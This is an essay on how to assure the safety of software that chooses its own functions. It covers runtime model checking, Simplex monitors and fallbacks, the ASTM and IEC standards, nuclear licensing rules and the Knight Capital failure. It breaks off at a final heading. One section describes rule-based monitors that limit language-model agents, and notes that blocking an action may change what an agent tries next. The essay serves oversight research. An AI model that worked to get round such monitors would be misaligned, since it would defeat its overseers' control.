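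A supporter of approved tables could reply that, for a vehicle this small, the engineers might as well run PRISM on shore. If they divided each sensor's rate into ten bands, the table would have 1,000 rows and take about 25 minutes to compute. With six sensors, it would have a million rows, and each row would take longer to compute. Checking during operation is therefore most useful when there are too many circumstances to tabulate but few enough configurations to check in the time available.

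### An assurance case with blanks in it

ENTRUST also produces the argument that someone must present to an owner or regulator. Engineers draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which industry widely uses for assurance cases. The top claim is that the system always meets its requirements. Two claims support it: the current configuration meets them, and the controller will move to another suitable configuration after a change. Further down, each requirement has its own branch ending in a piece of evidence.

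Before deployment, the engineers can complete the argument's branch for the two-second rule, because UPPAAL has already verified it. The branches for measurements, energy and cost contain blanks, which the controller fills in with the configuration's name and PRISM's results whenever it adopts a configuration. The controller stores each completed version, so an investigator can later look up why the vehicle was using sensors 1 and 2 at a particular time. Anyone supervising the system can read the completed argument before approving a major change.

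The structure of the argument stays the same, so experts can review it at leisure before the mission. They still have to accept conclusions that depend on evidence no human has seen. This is a large step from aviation practice, where the evidence for every configuration exists before certification. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tested ENTRUST in real-world conditions, which they would need to do to gather the evidence for approaching a regulator. They also leave important branches of the argument to conventional methods, including whether the requirements are complete and whether the vehicle obeys the controller's commands.

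### A verified core that checks the rest

ENTRUST checks whether combinations of working parts will perform well enough. In *Self-Verification as the Key Technology for Next Generation Electronic Systems*, Drechsler, Le and Soeken (2014) propose verifying the parts themselves while the system runs. Because they consider modern chips too complex for manufacturers to verify completely before sale, they would build a core small enough to prove entirely correct, such as a simple 32-bit processor with a basic operating system, and equip it with verification tools.

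The manufacturer could then include a module that it has not fully verified, together with the properties it could not prove. Before the module receives an input, the core checks whether the properties hold for that input. If they do, the module runs; if not, an exception routine takes over. Checking every input is safe but slow, so the core also records which inputs occur and tries to prove the properties for all inputs of that kind. Once it succeeds, such inputs can go to the module without a check.

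For the warehouse robot, this might mean that nobody has managed to verify load lifting for every possible weight and height. If the pallets in one warehouse all weigh between 200 and 600 kilograms, the core could prove the module correct for just those weights, which is a much smaller problem, and keep checking any others individually.

Drechsler and colleagues also want the core to extend itself. If it detects that programs often multiply a number and then shift the result, it could build a circuit that does both at once and prove that the circuit gives the same results as the two separate instructions. This goes beyond choosing among prewritten modules, but the standard of correctness is unusually clear because the new circuit must match the old instructions.

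The experimental support is slight, since the team verified an 8-bit adder, which is much simpler than a depth camera. On a simulated processor, they tried every value for some of the bits and reasoned symbolically about the others. Splitting the bits equally between the two methods took 12.6 million instructions, compared with 247 million for trying every value and 14.5 million for symbolic reasoning alone. The symbolic reasoning program has only 1,850 lines of code, so a proof tool can evidently fit on a small device.

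### Making the checks faster

Gerasimou, Calinescu and Banks found in *Efficient Runtime Quantitative Verification Using Caching, Lookahead and Nearly-Optimal Reconfiguration* that run-time verification was often too slow for real systems. To speed it up, they keep the results of recent checks, check likely future situations in advance, and accept a configuration that is nearly the best. Calinescu and colleagues report that caching and looking ahead made selection more than ten times as fast in many scenarios on a variant of the underwater vehicle.

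Engineers can also do the difficult algebra before deployment. In *parametric model checking*, the checker leaves the unknown probabilities as symbols and returns a formula. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters for Quantitative Verification*, use a fruit-picking robot as their example. It gets into position with probability a, its arm then misses the fruit with probability b, and after a miss it tries again from the beginning with probability c. Its overall probability of success S satisfies S = a(1 − b) + abcS, and therefore

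S = a(1 − b) / (1 − abc)

With a = 0.9, b = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the robot succeeds about 73 per cent of the time. If its gripper wears out and b rises to 0.5, success falls to 58 per cent. The robot can work this out with a few multiplications and one division, so it doesn't need to run a model checker again. Formulas for larger systems can be much longer, but the slow step is deriving them, which is done before the system runs, when there is plenty of time.

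A third method is to verify related models together. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes techniques for verifying whole families of probabilistic models. Researchers have used these techniques to check several configurations of a self-adaptive system efficiently.

### Letting a language model propose

Language models can write control rules quickly, but the rules are not guaranteed to work. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) therefore check every set of rules with PRISM before the system uses it. In their main example, a robot must visit three places in order on a grid while an obstacle patrols part of the map. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips to one side. The robot must reach each place with probability at least 0.8 and avoid the obstacle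 on each leg with probability at least 0.7.

When the robot receives a new map, its manager first checks whether the current rules meet these requirements on that map. If they do not, it checks the other rules in its library. It prompts the language model for new rules only if all of those fail. PRISM then identifies situations in which the new rules are likely to fail, and the language model revises them. After one such report, the model added a condition that ruled out moves from which the robot could slip into the obstacle's path. If the manager still has no rules that pass, it postpones the run.

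The manager rejects stored rules even if they narrowly miss a requirement. In one example, the stored rules met a requirement with a probability of only 0.793, so the manager obtained new ones that reached 0.822. On grid maps that the language model had not seen, about 90 per cent of the checks succeeded, compared with at most 77 per cent for the alternative methods. Checking stored rules was also 15 to 103 times as fast as using PRISM to work out a strategy for each map from scratch.

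This division of work is sensible because a poor suggestion from the language model wastes time but never reaches the robot unchecked. The stored rules are equivalent to modules, but writing new ones during operation means the stock is no longer fixed. An organisation that wants to keep it fixed could fill the library before deployment and then turn off the language model, but it would have to accept more postponed runs.

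### When the model is wrong

PRISM proves properties of a model, so a correct proof can approve a bad configuration if the model doesn't match how the vehicle actually operates at sea. Gerasimou and Zhao write that inaccurate or outdated values in the model give misleading results, which lead to wrong adaptation decisions.

The underwater vehicle has this weakness. Its controller reacts to changes in how often the sensors take measurements, but it calculates their accuracy from a formula. Gerasimou and colleagues suggest taking the accuracy figures from the sensors' technical specifications. Suppose algae grow on sensors 1 and 2 and raise α from 0.08 to 0.12. At 3.2 metres per second, the vehicle now gets about 17.3 accurate measurements per 10 metres. The measurement rate hasn't changed, so nothing triggers a new analysis, and the stored assurance case still lists 20.9. False or manipulated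 readings would cause the same kind of error.

One reply is to correct the model from experience. Bayesian updating combines an initial estimate p₀ with what the system observes. The engineers give the estimate a weight n₀, as if it came from that many earlier observations. If an event then happens k times in n attempts, the new estimate is

p = (n₀p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

Suppose the warehouse robot's engineers estimate that it overruns on 1 per cent of its stops from full speed, and give this estimate the weight of 200 stops. On the oily floor, it overruns on 4 of its next 10 stops. The estimate rises only to (2 + 4)/210, or 2.9 per cent. With a weight of 10, it would have risen to 20.5 per cent. A large weight keeps a few chance overruns from distorting the estimate, but it also delays the response to a real change. With either weight, the estimate rises only after the robot has overrun. Updating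 therefore works well for frequent, harmless failures, such as inaccurate salinity readings, and poorly for rare, dangerous ones.

The initial estimate matters a lot for those rare events, but experts often cannot supply it. Gerasimou and Zhao note that few people know how often a picking arm misses, but an operator may well know that 200 earlier missions had an average success rate of 80 per cent and took 4.75 seconds on average. Before deployment, their method searches for values inside the model that would reproduce these overall results, which gives later updating a better starting point.

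The other reply is to state how uncertain the values are. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) calculates upper and lower bounds for the rates in the model, so the checker returns a range for each requirement instead of a single number. The study applied this to an underwater robot that cleans chains, with bounds on how often cleaning succeeds, fails or damages the robot.

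Suppose the engineers of the three-sensor vehicle know only that α lies between 0.06 and 0.10. At 3.2 metres per second, sensors 1 and 2 would then provide between 19.1 and 22.7 accurate measurements. A cautious selector would reject this configuration and slow the vehicle to 3 metres per second, where even the worst case gives 21. The uncertainty would make the mission slightly longer, which seems acceptable. If the bounds were very wide, however, no configuration would pass and the vehicle would not move.

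Both replies deal with wrong numbers, but they do not help if the model leaves something out. The robot could learn from the oil only because its engineers had included overrunning in the model. If they had modelled only the battery and the camera, it could have kept skidding without changing any of its estimates. Cheng and colleagues list modelling uncertainty and judging the quality of run-time models among the field's open problems.

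The two-second rule does not solve this problem either, because a check that relies on a wrong model can wrongly approve a choice well within two seconds. Catching that mistake requires checking what the vehicle does, for example with a monitor whose limits do not depend on a model of each configuration.

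## Third position: let a small verified monitor limit the rest

Whether the warehouse robot hits a rack depends on the distance to the rack, the robot's speed and its brakes. A monitor can check these without information about why the selector chose the current configuration. The third position is therefore to verify only a monitor and a fallback, which must keep the system safe even when the selector chooses badly.

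This approach is attractive for software that reconfigures itself because verification work no longer grows with the number of combinations. A sixth module would double the robot's combinations, but the monitor and the fallback would stay the same unless the module affected how the robot moves, brakes or detects obstacles. The manufacturer could also replace a rule-based selector with a trained model and keep most of the safety argument.

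### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha set out the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this approach with a sorting program. If engineers have proved a slow sorting method correct but cannot prove a fast, complicated one, they can still run the fast one inside a small verified program. That program lets the fast method rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, since otherwise a faulty method could pass the check by returning an empty list. It then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast method takes longer than promised,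 the slow method sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct whatever the fast method does. This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it.

Such a check is rarely possible for machines, since there may be no way to tell whether a particular steering command is correct. Sha's *Simplex architecture* therefore uses a weaker test. Its decision logic accepts any command from a complex controller as long as a simple controller could still recover the system afterwards. In the warehouse robot, the selector and its modules are the complex controller, the fallback is the simple one, and the monitor contains the decision logic.

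Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

Engineers have to verify three properties: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part always runs on time, and it works despite every fault the engineers have assumed. The first is hard to achieve when both parts run on one computer. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that divides a single chip into two isolated virtual machines. One runs the neural network. The other runs the monitor and the fallback, and only it can send commands to the motors.

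### The recoverable region

A robot moving at 3 metres per second towards a rack 3 metres away can no longer avoid a collision if it can slow down by only 1 metre per second each second. The monitor therefore has to intervene while the fallback can still keep the system safe. The states in which the fallback can do this form the *recoverable region*. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) defines the decision logic as handing over control whenever the system is about to leave this region. It has to act before the system reaches the edge, because measuring, deciding and switching take time, and the system keeps moving meanwhile.

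For the warehouse robot, the edge of the region is the stopping distance:

d = v²/(2a) + v·t

Here v is the speed, a is the deceleration, and t is the delay before the brakes take hold. The first term is the distance covered while braking and the second is the distance covered before braking starts. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the distances are:

| Speed | Deceleration 1 m/s² | Deceleration 0.5 m/s² |
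|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2.4 m | 4.4 m |
| 3 m/s | 5.1 m | 9.6 m |

Suppose the engineers set the monitor to brake when an obstacle is 2.4 metres away, which is right for ordinary driving at 2 metres per second. The selector then switches on fast driving, and the robot speeds up to 3 metres per second. It travels 0.6 metres before the brakes engage and hits the obstacle at about 2.3 metres per second, even though the monitor worked as designed.

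The engineers could permanently set the threshold to 5.1 metres, the value for the fastest module. In ordinary driving, the robot would then brake 2.7 metres earlier than necessary and keep stopping in aisles where it had enough room. Alternatively, the module manager could raise the threshold before the robot drives fast and lower it only after the robot has slowed down. It is probably best to calculate the threshold from the measured speed, because the monitor then doesn't need information about which modules are active. This would also let the robot approach a shelf at 0.2 metres per second, since it needs only 6 centimetres to stop at that speed.

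The monitor still depends on a model, although a very small one. On the oily floor, deceleration might fall to 0.5 m/s², and a robot that starts braking 5.1 metres from an obstacle would hit it at about 2.1 metres per second. A heavy pallet on a raised fork causes the same problem if the robot has to brake gently to avoid tipping over. The engineers can allow for both by always assuming the lower deceleration, but this limits the robot to 2.2 metres per second instead of 3 when it has 5.1 metres of clear floor. They also have to find the worst braking performance among the 20 permitted configurations, which is still much less work than building a safety case for each one.

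Few machines have a recoverable region that fits into one line of algebra. Nesti and colleagues estimated one for a pendulum that a motorised arm balances upright. Its state x consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. The team looked for a matrix P such that the fallback, a simple conventional controller, can recover the pendulum from every state with

xᵀPx < 1

The monitor calculates this number every 2 milliseconds. It takes control from the neural network when the number reaches 1 and returns it only when the number falls below 0.1, which prevents frequent switching.

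Strictly speaking, the monitor should predict the next state, since one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues omitted this prediction because their estimate of the region is cautious and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also tested the fallback from sampled points on the region's boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent. It recovered the pendulum every time, but they acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

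According to Maderbacher and colleagues, many designs assume that the fallback has been verified, and skipping that verification forfeits all of Simplex's intended safety guarantees. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback. This lets engineers use controllers that are hard to prove correct, but the design again depends on run-time calculations, as in the second position.

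### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

The best practical evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in F-16 fighters, where the unverified component is the pilot. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, performs a recovery manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the path is clear. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a dive and was less than four seconds from impact. The aircraft rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off.

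The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer Lockheed Martin's page, *Auto GCAS*, counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. Flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, and the laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. The saves are strong evidence that a monitor can work without predicting what the component it watches will do, but the counts don't include unnecessary interventions, and the system guards against only one kind of accident.

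Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that pulled up too early would spoil the mission, and pilots would want to switch it off. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that engineers adjusted the path predictions, recovery manoeuvres and altitude margins to protect pilots in more situations while reducing unnecessary activations. So even a monitor with a simple basic rule may need years of tuning before people accept it.

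### The ASTM standard

Aviation engineers call this approach *run-time assurance*. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21) sets out an architecture for it, mainly for unmanned aircraft. ASTM, an international standards organisation, lists this 2021 edition as active. The standard covers any "complex function" that has not gone through the usual aviation design process, such as a neural network, a commercial product or a human pilot. Designers surround the function with a monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and an input manager that checks the data. They must develop all of these components to the level of rigour a safety assessment requires.

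The standard distinguishes two limits. Crossing the *trigger threshold* starts a recovery, and crossing the *predefined bounds* means that the whole arrangement has failed. For the robot at 3 metres per second, the threshold is a distance of 5.1 metres from the obstacle and the bound is contact with it. Designers have to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. Both limits may change during operation, as the robot's threshold does with its speed, but according to the standard, limits that change can be imprecise and may need an extra margin.

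Designers also have to calculate the *coverage*, the set of conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and a recovery function can deal with it:

coverage = (conditions the monitors handle) ∩ (conditions the recovery functions handle)

Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor has a laser scanner that detects obstacles up to 8 metres away. At 3 metres per second with a heavy pallet on its raised fork, the robot needs 9.6 metres to stop. The monitor doesn't cover this situation, so the standard requires designers to keep the robot out of it. They could cap the speed at 2.7 metres per second when the fork is up, or forbid the combination. Some configurations therefore still need approval, but only those that affect the monitor or the fallback.

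Run-time assurance suits self-changing software because manufacturers can improve the complex function after certification while changing as little as possible of what the authority approved. ASTM adds that run-time assurance should not replace good design of the complex function. The standard does not amount to regulatory approval. When ASTM developed it, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions.

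### Monitors around learned controllers

Nesti and colleagues also tested their architecture on a small rover that a neural network steered along a corridor about 20 metres long and two metres wide. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stops it until a person confirms it may continue. The team set the forward distances that trigger these steps to suit the rover's top speed of about 3 metres per second. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

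Nesti and colleagues weakened the monitor by choosing smaller sideways distances, because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in such a narrow corridor. They considered this acceptable because the network's output could not exceed 1 metre per second. In a simulated cyberattack, they doubled the network's output. The rover swerved more, but the monitor slowed it down and it reached the end without a safety stop. This result is encouraging, but the sideways protection relied on a limit in the unverified part, and the attack removed that limit. The warehouse robot has the same weakness if its threshold assumes that fast driving is off.

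A monitor can intervene often without making a system less useful. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a learned drone controller with a *shield*, a monitor that can modify or override commands. On one of five missions, the drone succeeded in 7 of 36 flights without the shield and 19 of 36 with it. The shield evidently helped, but it could not make a weak controller reliable. Over all five missions, it intervened an average of 6.7 times per flight, and 94 of 180 flights succeeded.

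Many interventions are unnecessary because engineers have underestimated the recoverable region. Methods for proving that a fallback is safe often accumulate rounding and approximation errors, so they leave out states from which it could recover. Maderbacher and colleagues developed a method that expands the known region while the system runs. If the complex controller proposes a command that would take the system outside this region, the fallback takes over. The software then checks whether the fallback could have recovered from the state the command would have produced. If it could, the software adds that state and those reachable from it to the region, and the monitor no longer intervenes there. Otherwise, the software looks for a short series of commands that leads back to the known region. The monitor keeps its guarantee because the region grows only after a proof. The team demonstrated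 the method on a self-driving racing car.

### When the monitor and the system share a sensor

Two programs that use the same faulty sensor can make the same mistake. If the warehouse robot's monitor relied on the depth camera, the same dust would mislead both the monitor and the fast-driving function, and the selector could switch the camera off. The monitor therefore needs its own laser scanner, which has to be part of the core.

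Nesti and colleagues kept camera images out of their rover's monitor because distance estimates from cameras are less accurate. But their neural network steers by the same laser measurements as the monitor. If the laser scanner failed to detect a glass door, the network could steer the rover towards the door, and the monitor would not stop it.

ASTM's answer is the input manager, which rejects impossible values, compares sensors with one another and checks whether their readings fit how the vehicle can move. If the warehouse robot's wheels have turned far enough to cover a metre but the distance to the wall ahead hasn't changed, either the scanner is wrong or the wheels are slipping, and either is a good reason to slow down.

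Another answer is to intervene when the system is uncertain. Crenshaw's fleet of laboratory cars sometimes collided because the vision system misjudged their locations. She used Simplex to improve the vision system, which then located cars correctly at least 99 per cent of the time and reported a confidence level. Other software could stop a car if its location was too uncertain. This only works if the sensor's confidence level falls when its readings are wrong. A scanner that reports an occupied aisle as empty with high confidence is still dangerous, so critical systems need a second sensor that works on a different principle.

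### Rules around language-model agents

An AI agent that chooses among ready-made tools also needs limits on what it can do with them. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, make it reconsider or substitute a prescribed action.

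In tests, these rules prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe code executions and all the hazardous actions in a set of robot tasks, with a delay of milliseconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did worse, identifying only about 71 per cent of the risks in the robot tasks. A monitor's quality therefore depends on who wrote its rules and which risks they anticipated, and cannot be judged by its speed.

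Some rules are also much easier to enforce than others. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, compares a daily spending cap with a ban on emailing private data to unapproved recipients. For the cap, the monitor keeps a running total for each recipient and allows a new payment v only if

amount already sent today + v ≤ cap

To enforce the email rule, a program must judge whether a text contains private data, and it will sometimes be wrong. If engineers make it stricter, it misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless emails. Ray proves that any given information allows a best possible trade-off between these errors, and that adding software that uses the same information cannot improve on it. Blocking an action may also change what the agent tries next, so error rates measured without the monitor may not hold once it is in place.

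Engineers can often replace a rule that they cannot check with a stricter one that they can. Forbidding all emails to unapproved recipients prevents the leak without judging their content, and assuming that the floor is slippery everywhere protects the robot without an oil detector. Both rules make the system somewhat less useful, and they cover only the dangers that somebody anticipated. *MetaAct* (2026) addresses this second limit by deriving new rules from an agent's own failures and testing them on replays. However, it builds the rules from a fixed list of conditions, so it cannot prevent failures that those conditions cannot describe.

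### When stopping is not safe

An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, as the warehouse robot usually can. Supporters of this position reply that a fallback can also keep the system running in a simpler way. The Boeing 777's secondary controller flies the aircraft, and the pendulum's fallback keeps it balanced. ASTM explicitly allows recovery functions that preserve some of the system's functionality.

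Such a fallback has to work quickly enough. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) criticises existing designs for guaranteeing recovery only eventually, and often from a small region. It proposes a way to design fallbacks that recover in time from the largest possible region.

The fallback also has to work on damaged equipment. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system responds to commands, so a fallback designed for the intact system may no longer work. If an underwater vehicle loses a thruster, its emergency controller may push it in the wrong direction. They therefore also monitor the uncertainty in the system's behaviour and use a fallback that tolerates larger changes. This extends the recoverable region to cover some kinds of damage, but engineers still have to decide in advance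 how much damage to allow for.

Software agents have a similar difficulty with actions that nobody can undo. Ray gives the example of requiring every payment to be followed eventually by a confirmation. A monitor that only allows or blocks actions cannot enforce this. If it allows the payment, the agent may never send the confirmation, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed. A bank could provide a fallback by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. If a system has no safe way to stop and no simple way to carry on, the monitor may detect the danger in time but has nothing to switch to.

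## Fourth position: keep self-chosen functions out of critical systems

Some engineers would not let software choose its own functions where a failure could kill people. They argue that software in these systems should be simple enough for its developers and inspectors to understand completely. That is already hard when a program always performs the same functions in the same order. If the program can rearrange itself, an inspector also has to work out how each module behaves alongside the others and what happens during every switch.

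The other three positions make this problem worse in one respect, because each adds software that can contain its own faults. A table of configurations needs a protocol so that the computers agree on a row, run-time checking needs a model and a model checker, and a monitor needs a fallback.

Under this position, the warehouse robot would always run motor control, the emergency stop and obstacle braking in one fixed arrangement that the selector cannot change. The selector could still switch remote assistance on and off, but it could not control energy saving if the power cap might weaken the brakes or the laser scanner.

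### How IEC 61508 grades dynamic reconfiguration

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it, and several industries have based their own standards on it. Its third part covers any software in such a system and software used to develop one (IEC, 2010). Engineers analyse the risk and give each safety function a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding.

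Part 3 contains tables of design techniques with a grade for each level. In a December 1997 draft of the first edition, IEC (1997) gives these grades to four techniques that bear on self-changing software:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic reconfiguration | no recommendation | not recommended | not recommended | not recommended |
| Correcting faults with artificial intelligence | no recommendation | not recommended | not recommended | not recommended |
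| "Safety bag" (an independent monitor) | no recommendation | recommended | recommended | recommended |
| Graceful degradation | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |

The 2010 edition still has an entry for dynamic reconfiguration. No newer edition appears in Lundteigen's *Functional safety* (2026), a Norwegian university course text revised in July 2026.

Developers may still use a technique rated "not recommended", but they have to explain why during safety planning and agree the reasons with the assessor. They have to do the same if they leave out a highly recommended technique.

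CASS (2023), a template for assessing software against the 2010 edition, indicates what the assessor would ask. Developers must justify their choice of techniques at every level. They need safety requirements for each mode of operation and for the transitions between modes, and any configuration data that expresses requirements must specify the authorised combinations of settings. A short table of approved configurations, like the one for aircraft computers, could plausibly meet these requirements. Meeting them would be much harder with a selector that assembles unlisted combinations.

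Part 7 of the standard describes the techniques. Its first edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), presents dynamic reconfiguration as a way to keep a system working despite an internal fault. The system detects failed hardware and moves its functions to the remaining hardware. This can also work for failed software if the system has enough redundancy.

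Part 7 does not explain the poor grade, but its advice on memory suggests a reason. It warns against allocating memory for variables while the program runs, because the outcome depends on the state of the system at that moment and the program may overwrite other data. Reconfiguration also depends on the system's state at the time, so testers would struggle to reproduce every case.

Dynamic reconfiguration closely resembles graceful degradation, in which a system that runs short of resources drops its less important functions to keep the more important ones. In one of Part 7's examples, the hardware for system control fails and the hardware for error logging takes over its work. This also moves a function onto surviving hardware, yet IEC recommends graceful degradation at every level. The difference is probably that in graceful degradation, designers set the priorities in advance. A developer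 could describe some designs under either name, and the discussion with the assessor would then be about how much the program decides for itself.

### An opening for AI

The grades may change, because ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), lists the entry on dynamic reconfiguration as under review for future editions of IEC 61508-3. TR 5469 also extends the term beyond recovery from failed hardware to include AI, such as a robot whose model keeps adjusting its weights as it learns.

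TR 5469 offers a way to decide how much scrutiny an AI component needs. It sorts components by their role in the system, which it calls the usage level. Three of the levels matter most for a trained selector:

| Usage level | Role of the AI component | Example in the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Belongs to the safety system and can make decisions | The selector decides when obstacle braking is active |
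| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The selector switches fast driving on and off |
| D | Lies outside the safety function and is isolated from it | The selector controls nothing that affects driving, braking or lifting |

It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to fill gaps in those standards, and no adequate methods are known yet for Class III. A Class III component is therefore acceptable only at level D, where isolation protects the safety function. Level D is also the only level where a component may keep learning during operation.

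Fast driving belongs at level C because it changes how often the robot needs its brakes to prevent a collision. Suppose the braking monitor fails once in every 1,000 emergencies. With 10 emergencies a year, it would allow one collision per century on average. If the selector used fast driving so often that there were 100 emergencies a year, the same monitor would allow one per decade. The selector's quality therefore affects safety even when the monitor is verified, and the monitor has to be reliable enough for the number of emergencies the selector creates.

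TR 5469 is guidance, according to *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, an explanation by the certification company Nemko. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would go further. Its first part sets requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions around AI, and for AI as a development tool, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. The third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will contain examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

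### What nuclear regulators ask for

Nuclear regulators are less willing to accommodate new technology. Authorities and technical organisations from nine countries, including the United Kingdom, Canada, China and South Korea, have agreed on the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026). The members use the document routinely, though it is not a regulation. In this revision, they state that their positions still apply to autonomous systems and AI, including machine learning. The positions are strictest for the systems most critical to safety.

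For the architecture, the task force wants designers to analyse every state of the system and identify the hazardous ones. After a fault, the system must move to states the designers have shown to be safe. The members accept fault tolerance but warn that a failure in the mechanism providing it can endanger the system. They add that fault tolerance works best when components are already reliable and engineers know which faults to expect. A program has the least need to invent its own response under those conditions.

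The implementation rules are meant to make software execution predictable. Code should run in a fixed sequence as far as possible. It may not change its own instructions or allocate more memory while running, and the operating system should create all its tasks at start-up. A program that loads and removes modules while running would almost certainly break these rules, but one that keeps a few functions permanently in memory and chooses between them with a simple, fully tested condition might comply.

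The rules for changing software are just as strict. The program and its fixed data must be in read-only memory, so that neither a person nor a malfunction can alter them during operation. The task force does not distinguish between major and minor changes to safety systems, because even a small change can introduce a dangerous error. Each change needs an analysis of its effects, an independent review and tests on the installed system. The safety documentation must be up to date before the changed software goes into use. Once a reactor contains fuel, a safety system should undergo only one software change at a time.

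The regulators' remarks on testing explain much of this caution. If a shelf holds 100 kilograms in one test and 300 in another, an engineer can assume that it will hold 200. The task force points out that this reasoning does not work for digital systems, so testers cannot use it to decide how many tests are enough. If the warehouse robot works in two configurations, that does not show that it will work in a third, even one that looks like something in between.

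A trained neural network could satisfy some of these rules, since its calculations can run in a fixed order and its weights can sit in read-only memory. But the task force also requires developers to trace code to the software requirements and verify it against them. This is hard to do with a network's weights, so the decision not to write separate rules for AI keeps most trained selectors out of the most critical systems.

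The regulators expect complex software to remain in power plants, but they distrust very high reliability claims for it. They recommend keeping those claims low for complex control systems and reducing the risk elsewhere, for example with a simple protection system. This resembles the third position, except that the protection system has to meet all the rules above and the self-changing software must stay outside it.

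### Knight Capital and the function nobody had deleted

A self-selecting program always contains code that it is not using. The task force lists unused code among possible security vulnerabilities and notes that such weaknesses can go unnoticed for a long time. Unused code can also cause serious damage by accident, as it did at the American trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in an order of October 2013.

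Knight's order router split large customer orders, called parent orders, into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending orders once a parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop at that point.

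In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The developers meant to replace Power Peg with new code, and they reused Power Peg's old activation flag. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading began, the flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

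That server kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

The Power Peg case shows how an inactive function can become dangerous while the program around it changes. It is not evidence that selectors make bad choices, because the function was activated by people who reused the flag and missed the server, not by software choosing it. Someone who updates the warehouse robot's motor control might retest the modules in daily use and forget load lifting, which has been off for months. A selector could then switch load lifting on at any moment, even if no technician made a mistake like the one with Power Peg.

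Two routine safety checks address the mistake on the eighth server. Assessors who use the CASS template look for procedures to ensure that new software completely replaces earlier versions. The nuclear regulators require a version number in the code itself and a check of the software after loading.

Aviation's software guideline, DO-178C, treats unused code more selectively, separating *dead code* from *deactivated code*. Dead code is left in a program by mistake, serves no requirement and can never run, and developers should normally remove it. Deactivated code is there on purpose. If it is never meant to run in a particular aircraft, developers have to show that it cannot start by accident. If it runs only in certain configurations, they have to test it in those.

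Under these rules, Knight would have had to delete Power Peg or prove that no flag could start it. The robot's modules are deactivated code of the kind that runs in certain configurations, so aviation practice would permit them after suitable tests. Inactive code is therefore a weaker reason for refusal than it first seems. The harder requirement is to repeat the tests whenever something the inactive module depends on changes.

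### What refusal costs

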